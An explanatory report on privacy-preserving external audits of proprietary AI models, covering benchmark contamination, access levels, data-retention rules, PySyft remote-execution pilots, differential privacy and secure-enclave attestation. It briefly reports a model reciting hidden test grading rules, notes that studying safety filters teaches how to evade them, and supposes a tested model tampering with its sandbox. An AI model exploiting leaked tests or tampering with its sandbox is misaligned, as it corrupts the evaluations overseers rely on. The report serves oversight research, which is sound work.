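# Privacy-preserving external audits of proprietary AI models

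## Whose secrets an outside audit of a closed AI model exposes

In an external audit of an AI model, an outside auditor, or evaluator, tests the model or checks claims made about it by its developer, the company that built it. Such audits are now a normal part of releasing the most capable language models. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation group Apollo Research both tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access.

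Most of the leading models are closed. The developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on machines it controls, and everyone else sends prompts through an interface and reads the replies. An auditor can download an open model and test it without anyone else seeing the questions. With a closed model, either the auditor tests through the developer's interface, where the developer can read the questions, or the developer hands over its main asset by sending the auditor the weights.

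In practice, the auditor reveals its test to the model's developer. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has been given a readable copy of a leading closed model's weights so that a test could stay secret.

### What leaked questions do to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. When some of them get into a model's training data, the score partly measures memory, and researchers call the benchmark contaminated. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions it hasn't seen, and an auditor tests it on 500 questions, 100 of which were in its training data. If it answers all 100 of those correctly and 60% of the other 400, which is 240, the auditor reports a score of 340 out of 500, or 68%.

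If a model's true ability is *p* and a share *c* of the questions has leaked, its score is *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). A 20% leak would raise a model that solves 20% of the questions to 36%, but one that solves 90% only to 92%, so contamination inflates weak models' scores most and narrows the gaps between models. Chance would move a 500-question score by about two points either way, so an eight-point gain looks like a solid finding, and an auditor can't detect the leak from the score alone.

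Leaked test prompts can also make a model look safer than it is. If the test counts harmful replies and the developer's refusal training happens to include some of the test prompts, the model learns to refuse those prompts but may still answer similar ones.

Recent evidence suggests that test questions leak into training data fairly often. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models fresh from the main training run, before any later tuning) on 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. The study counted a question as leaked only if its full text, its options or context, and its reference answer all matched. By that count, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had leaked 96.3% of HumanEval (a coding test), 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA, and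 80.1% of GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). Marking every leaked question wrong cut the model's average from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last of the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only about 1.5 points.

That correction underestimates ability. In the worked example, a model whose true ability is 60% would score 240 out of 500, or 48%, because it loses credit for leaked questions it would have solved anyway. The gap between the four models is still hard to explain without leaks.

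*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated an earlier probe of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses hidden tests to grade AI agents on tasks. According to an automatic judge, the model stated grading rules it had not been given on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but did not specify vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

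*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in controlled experiments with 2,048 new tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that a model could not work out through skill. Two fine-tuned versions of each model received the facts for opposite halves of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task, and the gain persisted when the tasks were reworded.

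In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) got a different result from Singh on rewording. They trained small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies and jumped at about 100, but the gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models had to reproduce a whole memorised solution, while Singh's needed only one short link between a key and a value, which still held in the reworded task. An auditor therefore can't rely on paraphrase to cancel the effect of a leak.

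HumanEval, GSM8K and MATH have been on the public web for years, and none of these studies caught a developer training on questions that an auditor had sent in privately. The concern about private questions is inferred from how contamination works. Schaeffer and colleagues give some reason to think that one stray log file would do little harm, but their largest model had only 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) counts at least five kinds of contamination, and a private test set addresses only one of them.

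Some questions also need protection because they are dangerous to publish. The private prompts of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, cover chemical, biological and nuclear hazards as well as cyberattacks. Publishing a government's test may be more dangerous, since a list of questions about a pathogen shows a reader which steps the government's experts consider difficult. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that confidentiality will matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

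### Why developers guard the weights

A developer's weights represent a very large investment, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals. The developer can close an auditor's account on its interface, but it can't recall a copy of the weights. A confidentiality agreement lets the developer sue the auditor, but that helps little once a copy has reached a rival or a criminal group.

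Smaller disclosures also carry risks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's replies can work out parts of its architecture. One who studies the safety filters learns how to get past them, and a dishonest one could use a version of the model without refusals to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Charnock and colleagues think such leaks are unlikely and can be managed with the precautions other industries use for visiting auditors, such as accounts that expire, on-site reading rooms and escorts. That seems plausible for documents but is less reassuring for weights, because a single leak would be permanent.

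### The ladder of access

An auditor's access to a closed model can range from a chat window to a full copy of the weights, with many arrangements in between. Each step up in access lets the auditor ask a new kind of question and exposes another of the developer's secrets.

| Rung | What the auditor gets | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Replies to prompts, sometimes from a version without refusals | The model's behaviour |
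| Probabilities and reasoning text | How likely the model rated each possible next word; the working it writes before a reply | Clues to its size and design; reasoning that rivals could imitate |
| Internals | The values inside the network as it runs, and how they respond to changes | Much of the architecture and, without safeguards, the weights |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further | How easily its safeguards come off |
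| Training records | Data, source code, logs, internal test results | The recipe |
| Staff | Conversations with the people who built and tested the model | Whatever those people know |

The order is rough. An auditor can interview staff without seeing an activation (one of the values inside the running network), and a developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface that never releases the weights. Authors also disagree on the labels. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, together with reading the internals, and allow that black-box access sometimes includes the reasoning text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts reasoning text under "gray-box" and custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box", next to training data and company documents. A developer's statement that it gave an evaluator grey-box access therefore doesn't establish what the evaluator could see or do.

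Auditors usually get little access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they rarely if ever receive training data, reasoning text, model internals or even basic documentation, and developers decide what they do receive. Charnock and colleagues, also writing in January 2026, saw some improvement, with a few recent evaluations including reasoning text and longer test periods. Testing time can also be short, as when the UK institute and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

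Auditors want deeper access because queries alone can miss capabilities that fine-tuning or inspecting the model's internals uncovers. But deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets and more of the auditor's, since the auditor's fine-tuning data and analysis code reveal the test's method as well as its questions.

### What a promise not to log covers

Until recently, auditors and developers normally relied on contracts to protect each other's secrets. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement about the model, and the developer signs a zero-logging or zero-data-retention agreement, promising to keep no record of a prompt after the model replies. Isaac and colleagues, who work for a developer, say that such agreements have long kept outside test prompts confidential, and no public evidence contradicts them.

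An auditor cannot check whether the developer has kept its prompts. They reach the developer in readable form, and a debugging copy or a misconfigured server could accidentally preserve them. According to *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs abstract puzzle tests for AI, requires zero data retention from every company whose model it tests, but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. It therefore calls the set it uses for commercial models "Semi-Private". It replaces its benchmarks roughly once a year and watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap may mean that the hidden tasks have leaked. Only a handful of trusted parties have access to a further set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes only that last set as "theoretically" free from leakage.

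In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the condition that it would keep all prompts and replies for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests under that rule and that some other evaluators held back their private prompts. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic said it keeps the data because sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so a detector has to look back over stored traffic. The company also said it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

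Customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced a system that lets them keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, with zero retention for eligible customers in the meantime. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own way to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. As of November 2026, the default retention period in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the terms for its strongest models, is still 30 days, and longer where a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it. The interim exemption is for customers' "own internal business applications", and Anthropic may withdraw it. It is unclear whether an outside audit would qualify.

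These rules suit audits of dangerous capabilities especially badly. Questions about making a pathogen look exactly like misuse to an automatic monitor. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The prompts an auditor most wants to hide are therefore the most likely to trigger a safety investigation, which is one of the grounds for keeping them longer.

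### Testing without handing over either secret

Both sides could give the weights and the questions to a third party they trust, but that organisation would then know more than either of them and would itself need oversight. In 2020, Trask and several co-authors treated this as a general problem of how to let information serve an agreed use and no other, which they called structured transparency. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues restate the five-part framework in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*.

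In an audit, these five properties mean roughly the following. Input privacy lets a machine process the questions and the weights while neither side reads the other's. Output privacy limits what the results reveal, since an auditor who gets a probability for every word of every answer learns far more about the model than one who gets a single score. Input verification lets the auditor confirm which model is being tested, and output verification lets them confirm that the score came from the agreed computation. Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement and whose consent they need. A zero-logging contract provides all five only as promises. The techniques below replace some of these promises with technical safeguards, but none replaces all of them.

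In remote execution, the auditor sends code to the developer to run on the model. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, from the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, describes the process. The developer supplies fake data with the same structure as the real data, and the auditor writes code against it. The developer then reads and approves the code, runs it on the real system and releases only the answer. This protects the developer well, but it hardly protects the auditor if the code contains the audit questions, because the developer reads it.

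A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software loaded in the enclave. The auditor and the model's owner both check this report before sending anything to the enclave, and neither can observe the test while it runs.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as if a customer could prove to a barman that she is over 18 without showing her date of birth or address. In an audit, the developer publishes a commitment, a short value that prevents it from swapping the weights later, and then proves that those weights produced the reported score. The weights stay hidden, but the developer needs to see the test questions because it does the computing.

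Secure multi-party computation does not need a special chip. The parties exchange scrambled messages that let them jointly compute a result while each keeps its own input private. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing how much either has. The method requires a very large volume of messages, which grows with the size of the computation.

### Who still has to be trusted

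Each arrangement still requires some trust, but who must trust whom varies. The auditor may have to trust the developer to delete the prompts and to provide for testing the same model it sells to the public. The developer may have to trust the auditor not to copy what it sees and to report the score honestly if it stays private until publication.

Enclaves bring in two further parties, the cloud host and the chip maker. The host physically controls the machine. The chip maker builds the secret keys into the processor and vouches for them, and if those keys leak, the attestation is worthless. Trask and colleagues argue that the host and the chip maker would have to collude to break the arrangement, so a user who thinks collusion is unlikely can treat the guarantees as strong. How reassuring that is depends on who the host is, and in the 2026 pilot with a Gemini model, Google was both the developer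 and the cloud host.

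## Audits by remote execution at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

Remote execution has been tried at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, on recommender systems rather than chatbots. A recommender system is software, usually a machine-learning model, that picks which post or video a user sees next.

The trial came out of the Christchurch Call, a set of pledges for governments and internet companies. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Call after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. A government report later found that online content had helped to radicalise him. One pledge was to review whether the companies' algorithms steer users towards terrorist and violent extremist content. Outsiders could not easily check this because the evidence was in company logs that contained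 personal data and trade secrets.

In September 2022 Ardern and Macron announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter would back OpenMined in building free tools for independent study of such algorithms. Twitter's legal chief, Vijaya Gadde, called the work "a key building block" (RNZ, 2022). Meta, whose site had carried the Christchurch video, did not join the $1.5 million project, and neither did Google or TikTok (Rawhiti-Connell, *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*).

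The first phase ended on 11 November 2023. By then, OpenMined had installed its software at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and at the French video site Dailymotion, and four outside researchers had sent in queries and received results. OpenMined summarized the phase in *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an entry in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention a similar collaboration with Twitter, but OpenMined counts only the two platforms.

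### From mock data to an answer

The software is PySyft, an open-source library for the programming language Python. An audit with it runs as follows:

1. The platform sets up a PySyft server in its own cloud account and loads the real data. It also loads the fake version, known as mock data, and opens an account for the researcher.
2. The researcher writes an analysis in ordinary Python tools and debugs it on the mock data.
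3. She submits the code, with an explanation of the question it is meant to answer, and the server alerts the platform's staff.
4. The staff read the code and approve or refuse it.
5. If they approve, the server runs the code on the real data and the researcher downloads the answer. The data itself never leaves the platform.

Bejan (2024) walks through the same steps in *How To Study Data That You Do Not Have Access To*, with the US Census as the data owner. The steps aren't specific to AI, so any organisation with a table it can't share could use them.

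At Dailymotion, the table linked each video's ID, title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm amplified sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation of their method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. LinkedIn's table had about 70 million rows, each recording the post that ranked first in a member's feed during one session, according to OpenDP. LinkedIn required the researchers to use OpenDP's open-source privacy library.

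Mock data lets a researcher test whether her code runs, but not whether it will give meaningful results on the real data. If the mock scores go from 0 to 1 and the real ones from 0 to 100, a cut-off of 0.8 will select almost every video, and she may notice only when an odd result comes back. She then has to resubmit her code and wait for another review.

The main practical drawback is the wait for code reviews. OpenMined acknowledges this wait and the time that reviews take from data owners, and its remedy is to let the software approve some requests automatically. In October 2022, developers working on a link between PySyft and a Google library discussed how far to automate approval, according to meeting notes from TensorFlow (2022). At one extreme, the data owner would approve every request by hand. At the other, the server would scan the code for suspicious operations, such as reading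 files, and limit how much the answers could reveal. The pilots' software offered both manual and automatic privacy controls, with the manual ones intended for organisations new to the technology.

Reviewing code was still quicker than the alternatives. Researchers who wanted this kind of data had previously needed a custom-built interface, a trip to a secure building or a copy that they had to delete afterwards. They also took on legal liability for what they saw. Beers and Toner report that the researchers and Dailymotion could skip the extensive legal review because nobody in the pilots saw the underlying data.

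### What the researchers found

The researchers studied how LinkedIn spreads job postings across industries, how Dailymotion's algorithms treat suggestive videos, and how evenly each platform distributes recommendations. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, which summarises the project's technical report, they found that Dailymotion's algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. They also found that LinkedIn spreads content more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos get 75% of the recommendations.

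By that figure, an average video in Dailymotion's top tenth gets 27 times as many recommendations as an average video in the rest. Most uploads to any video site attract few viewers, so nearly any recommender would concentrate its recommendations on a small share of videos. A LinkedIn feed relies heavily on a member's own contacts, which spreads attention across many small audiences. The gap between the two companies may therefore come from their products more than from any choice about fairness. The LinkedIn table also held only the first post of each session, so the audit could not measure how exposure was distributed in the rest of the feed.

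The result on suggestive videos depends on the baseline. Suppose such videos make up 4% of both the catalogue and the recommendations. The algorithm is then neutral relative to the catalogue. But if viewers who search for videos themselves pick suggestive ones only 1% of the time, the algorithm recommends them at four times the rate those viewers choose them.

Both findings come from records of what the recommender had already done. The researchers could not create a test user with a chosen viewing history and see what the system would recommend next. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's later set-up, unlike this one, let evaluators supply their own inputs. This is a serious gap for the Call's original concern, because studying radicalisation requires knowing what the system recommends next to someone who has just watched an extremist video. None of the analyses that OpenMined lists dealt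 with extremist content.

### How an answer can leak

A platform can keep every row on its own servers and still reveal private facts through query results. A reviewer would catch a crude attempt, such as code that returns the first hundred rows labeled as a summary. Counts are harder to judge. Suppose a researcher asks how many members in a small town saw a certain post and gets 412. She then asks for the same count without the staff of one local firm and gets 411. If that firm has a single employee, she now knows that this person saw the post. A reviewer would probably have approved either query on its own.

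Differential privacy blocks this by adding random noise to each answer. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of answers *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

Adding or removing one person's data can't make any answer more than e^ε times as likely. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less an answer can reveal about anybody.

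For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks sharply at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the answer, divided by ε. One person changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The released number then falls within 2 of the truth about 63% of the time and within 6 about 95% of the time. The researcher's two counts might come back as 409 and 413, and she could learn almost nothing about the employee from the difference. Someone who thought it was 50–50 whether he had seen the post could become at most 62% sure from one such answer, since e^0.5 is about 1.65.

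A researcher could average out the noise by repeating the question. The mean of ten answers would typically be off by less than 1. The software therefore keeps a running total of epsilon, and ten answers at ε = 0.5 bring the total to 5. The worst-case guarantee is much weaker by then, because e^5 is about 148, and the same person could go from 50% to over 99% sure. Once the total reaches a set limit, called the privacy budget, the software stops answering.

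A researcher with a total budget of 5 could divide it in several ways:

| Number of counts | ε for each | Noise scale | 95% of answers fall within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 100 | 300 |

In a table of 70 million rows, an error of 6, or even 300, hardly affects a broad pattern such as the share of recommendations that go to popular videos, but it matters a great deal for counts of rare events. If eight users had moved from news clips to an extremist channel, the reported count could easily be 5 or 11 at ε = 0.5, and it would be useless at ε = 0.01. Differential privacy is therefore a poor fit for studying the small groups that the Christchurch Call most wanted to understand.

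The protection also depends on what counts as one person's data. A LinkedIn member who opens the feed 30 times adds 30 rows to a table with one row per session. If the noise is scaled to a single row, that member's guarantee would weaken from an ε of 0.5 to 15, unless the analyst caps how many rows each member contributes. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* describes an earlier LinkedIn system for marketing analysts that protects whole users rather than single rows and enforces a strict budget on the answers.

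Differential privacy protects the people in the data but not the company's trade secrets. The figure for Dailymotion's top videos reveals nothing about any viewer but might interest a competitor. Only the platform's review stops an answer from exposing trade secrets, which limits how much of the approval anyone would want to automate. If an audit returns a model's activations, they can also help an outsider reconstruct the model.

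### What the auditor takes on trust

The platform ran the code on its own servers, so the researchers had to trust that it used the full, real data and returned the real result. A dishonest platform could have deleted embarrassing records first or run the code on a cleaned-up copy. The noise makes such tampering harder to detect, because two honest runs of the same query give different numbers and a small discrepancy doesn't prove tampering. Beers and Toner list checks against deleted logs and swapped models as possible additions to future set-ups. Nothing suggests that LinkedIn or Dailymotion cheated. A doubtful auditor could create test accounts, record what the site recommends to them and compare the pattern with the platform's answers, though that would catch only large distortions.

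The platform also read the researchers' code. This did less harm than it would in a test of a language model, where a developer could train on the questions, because the logs already existed and reading the code could not change what the recommender had done. It would matter in a repeat audit, since the platform could adjust its system to the researchers' measure of amplification before the next round.

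The owner's power to refuse questions matters more. Beers and Toner write that in every deployment up to then, OpenMined's workflow had let the owner approve or deny each question. The platform also set the privacy budget, which decides how many questions a researcher can ask and how precise the answers are. Even if a company refuses nothing, researchers have reason to propose questions they expect it to accept. Beers and Toner want legislation to limit this power, and cite a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, that would require social media companies to give projects vetted by the National Science Foundation access to internal information.

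The audits were not fully independent in other respects, because the tool's makers, funder and test users overlapped. OpenMined announced that Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner, had pledged $500,000 to support the research. Two of the technical report's four authors, Jack Bandy and Dave Buckley, are also credited as co-authors of OpenMined's technical posts. Neither fact discredits the results.

OpenMined concluded from the pilots that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". That is a fair reading for aggregate questions about logs, since two companies let outsiders query data they would not have handed over. But both had volunteered, and OpenMined acknowledged in the same account that PySyft was not yet ready for private data without OpenMined's help. The pilots solved the platforms' problem of exposure, but auditors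 still could not verify the answers and needed to trust the host. OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used a secure enclave to remove that need.

### After the pilots

Neither LinkedIn nor Dailymotion appears to have hosted another audit of this kind, though the evidence is mostly a lack of reports of one. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) describes a global research network that participants "would like" to build in future phases. OpenMined wrote in similar terms when the organisers of the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris picked the project as one of 50 from 770 submissions, and named no new audit at either company. *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* (Ash, 2026), an October 2026 opinion article by the Christchurch Call Foundation's chief executive, discusses the Call's crisis protocol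 for terrorist attacks and a forthcoming benchmark for AI systems. It does not mention the algorithms initiative, but an opinion article may not cover all of an organisation's work.

Other organisations have also used the software. Beers and Toner describe a test programme with Reddit to give researchers bulk access to its data. They also describe work with the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy on joint analyses. OpenMined has since cited Reddit alongside LinkedIn and Dailymotion in evidence to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, on how researchers could access platforms' data.

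## The 2024 secure-enclave test by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran a small AI evaluation inside a secure enclave on a rented machine. The method was meant to hide the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. This arrangement needs less trust than the audits at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Both sides used public material in place of their secrets, so the trial tested the procedure more than the protection.

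### How an enclave shuts out its operator

A customer who rents a computer in the cloud normally trusts the provider not to read anything the customer's programs hold in memory, and not to run a different program from the one requested and send back invented results.

To prevent both, the processor derives a private signing key from secrets the chip maker built into it. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The processor also generates a separate random key when an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. According to AMD (2020), whose SEV-SNP enclaves the 2024 test used, this key sits in registers that no software can read directly. Even the hypervisor, the cloud company's program for dividing one physical computer among many customers,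 therefore gets only encrypted bytes if it copies the enclave's memory.

Encryption alone doesn't stop tampering. Suppose an enclave keeps a counter in memory so that a program can run only once. An operator who can't read the counter could still save the encrypted bytes while the counter is at zero, let the program run, and put the old bytes back to run it again. SEV-SNP prevents this by keeping a table of who owns each page of memory and letting only the owner write to it.

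The operator can still switch the machine off, since AMD doesn't guarantee that an enclave will keep running. AMD's white paper also excludes some attacks from the enclave's protections, such as tampering with the memory wiring while the machine is on. Researchers have published working attacks on enclaves.

Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with an enclave mode. The mode was still in public beta at the time of the test. In this mode, the GPU and the enclave on the main processor encrypt the data they send each other. Hardware barriers block outside reads of the H100's own memory, which is in the same package as the GPU chip and isn't encrypted.

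*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how a GPU proves its identity. Each GPU has its own fused key, which a chain of five certificates links to NVIDIA. Software in the main enclave then compares the GPU's firmware with a list of approved "golden" values. An audit on such a machine therefore relies on two chip makers.

### What the signed report covers

Attestation depends on hashing. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the file gives an entirely different fingerprint. As an enclave starts, the processor hashes the first piece of software before running it, that piece hashes the next one, and so on up to the application. A common way to record the chain is to keep one running value *h* and update it for each new layer *L*:

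*h*′ = H(*h* ‖ H(*L*))

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every layer and the order in which they load, so malicious software that loads third can't erase the evidence that it loaded.

The processor puts these measurements in a report and signs it. AMD's chips mix the version numbers of their firmware into the signing key, so a machine with old, faulty firmware can't pass for an updated one. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues describe what each user should check before sending any data:

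| What the user checks | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The signature traces back to the chip maker | The operator could write the report on an ordinary computer |
| The report includes a nonce, a random number the user has just supplied | The operator could resend a genuine report from last month |
| The report includes the public key that secures the user's connection | The operator could show one machine's report and collect the data on another |
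| The firmware is recent enough | The chip could have a known hole |
| Every hash matches the expected value | The enclave could be running software that copies the data out |

The user sends the data only if everything matches. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that automates this step. The machine starts with an encrypted disk, and a separate server releases the disk's key only after checking the hashes, so the disk stays locked if someone has altered the operating system.

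The hashes are useful only if the user knows what they should be. Building a program from its source code often leaves traces such as timestamps in the file, so two people who build the same code can get different hashes. A reproducible build removes those differences, so anyone can read the public source, build it, and get a file identical to the enclave's, bit for bit. Users who don't do this can rely on those who do, since a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch would expose a swap. The chip's lowest firmware layers are closed, so users have to trust the maker for those. Trask and colleagues note that every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to use against one particular victim.

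The attestation report describes the software as it was at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of what the machine loaded when it started. If that software allows remote logins, an administrator could later sign in and change the program, and the launch hash would still match. Trask and colleagues raise this problem, and their remedy is an operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen, and applications that can send out little or nothing. The user therefore has to judge whether the approved software can change after launch.

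Repeating the attestation check helps only partly. The machines in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* attest again about every 72 minutes, which confirms that they are still genuine and started from approved software, but wouldn't by itself reveal an edit to a running program. For the same reason, Trask and colleagues seem too hopeful when they speculate in *Double Blind Evals* that if a model under test tried to alter its own sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. That would need software that keeps measuring itself as it runs.

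The weights and the questions also arrive after launch, so the launch hash doesn't cover them. It identifies the program that will handle them.

### Two millionaires and one machine

The two users in an audit distrust both each other and the cloud company, as do the two millionaires who want to compare fortunes. An enclave lets the millionaires do this without the heavy exchange of messages that multi-party computation requires. One of them launches an enclave with a short public program that accepts two bank balances, outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and check the signed report, and then each sends in a balance over an encrypted connection. The one who launched the enclave can turn it off but has no other advantage.

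Both millionaires need to read the program closely, because it might let one of them repeat the comparison with a new number each time. She could enter 500 million, then 250 or 750 million depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Thirty rounds would reveal any fortune under a billion to the exact pound, even if the encryption worked. They have to agree on what the machine will compute, how often, and who gets the answer. In an audit, the weights and the questions take the place of the bank balances.

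### The rehearsal with GPT-2

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the three organisations' test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. To their knowledge, it was the first to use H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models. In place of the institute's secret questions, the test used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers.

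Anthropic and the institute each ran a PySyft server on their own machines. A third copy of PySyft ran inside the enclave, on a Microsoft Azure machine with an AMD processor and an H100. Connecting the three required changing firewall rules to let in traffic from another organisation, with explicit approval from both sides.

The procedure resembled the one at Dailymotion, except that there were two owners and either could block the computation. Each uploaded its asset and a mock version, and a researcher from either organisation could write the evaluation code using the mocks. The researcher then submitted the code with policies covering its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it. For example, a policy could limit the code to a single run, which would prevent the millionaire's guessing game.

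Anthropic and the institute reviewed the code and the policies separately. They could also check the enclave's report and read a shared log of all activity in the project. Each then signed the code without seeing the other's real asset. Once both had approved, the researcher started the run, and the servers sent GPT-2 and the five rows into the enclave through an encrypted channel. Only the researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down and cleared any remaining data.

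Microsoft's and NVIDIA's online services checked the attestation reports. Microsoft also hosted the machine, so users who rely on its part of the check have to trust their host. Trask and colleagues say that users don't need to trust the cloud company, because anyone could run such a checking service. Users could also verify AMD's signature themselves, which would be worth the effort for a secret model but hardly for GPT-2.

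The write-up gives no score for GPT-2, and five questions are too few to measure a model's accuracy well. A model that answers 55% of such questions correctly would get all five right about one time in 20.

### Twenty-eight minutes

Creating, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent the other 27 minutes, approximately, agreeing on what to run. Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the assets were in the enclave, which is consistent with these timings but less precise.

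Trask and colleagues attribute the 71 seconds to immature code, citing a benchmark in which enclave mode slows a GPU by less than 5%. They were more interested in the coordination time and want future research to find ways to avoid it.

In a full evaluation, running thousands of questions through a large model can take hours, while reviewing the code takes the same time for five questions as for 5,000. A 27-minute approval would matter little if an audit needed only one. But an auditor looking for dangerous abilities often has to try one approach, read the replies and change the method. If each of 20 revisions needed a new approval at this pace, the reviews would take everyone about nine hours.

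The real figure would probably be higher. The 28 minutes exclude the work of setting up the servers and getting permission inside each organisation. The team planned to assess how long each side took to collect its approvals, but the write-up gives no figure. The reviewers were also working with the people who had built the system, and a leak would have harmed nobody. A security team protecting a developer's real weights would presumably read the code more slowly and sometimes refuse it.

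Participants found the process too technical. They asked for a simpler signal that a result was sound, like the padlock browsers show for a secure connection. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, by a designer whose work at OpenMined informed the pilot, describes similar complaints. The designer held interviews and workshops between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, NGOs, policy advisers and academics. Even where the enclave worked, people struggled to interpret its guarantees and were unsure how the policies would be enforced. The designer's prototypes included a page where each party could discuss a proposed computation and vote on it. The account gives no counts, and a designer is likely to notice design problems, but OpenMined's engineers reached a similar view. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

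A padlock for audits, like the one in web browsers, would need a better interface and a maintained list of reviewed enclave software and its hashes. Browser makers have to keep a similar list of the certificate issuers they trust for their padlocks to work. An audit padlock would show that the agreed program had run, but not that the test was well designed, just as a browser padlock can appear on a fraudulent website.

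### What the rehearsal left open

The test showed that a government body and an AI company could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement with software. It gave no evidence that either would trust the set-up with something valuable. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 work produced useful feedback but did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. An evaluation of a Google Gemini model achieved that in August 2026.

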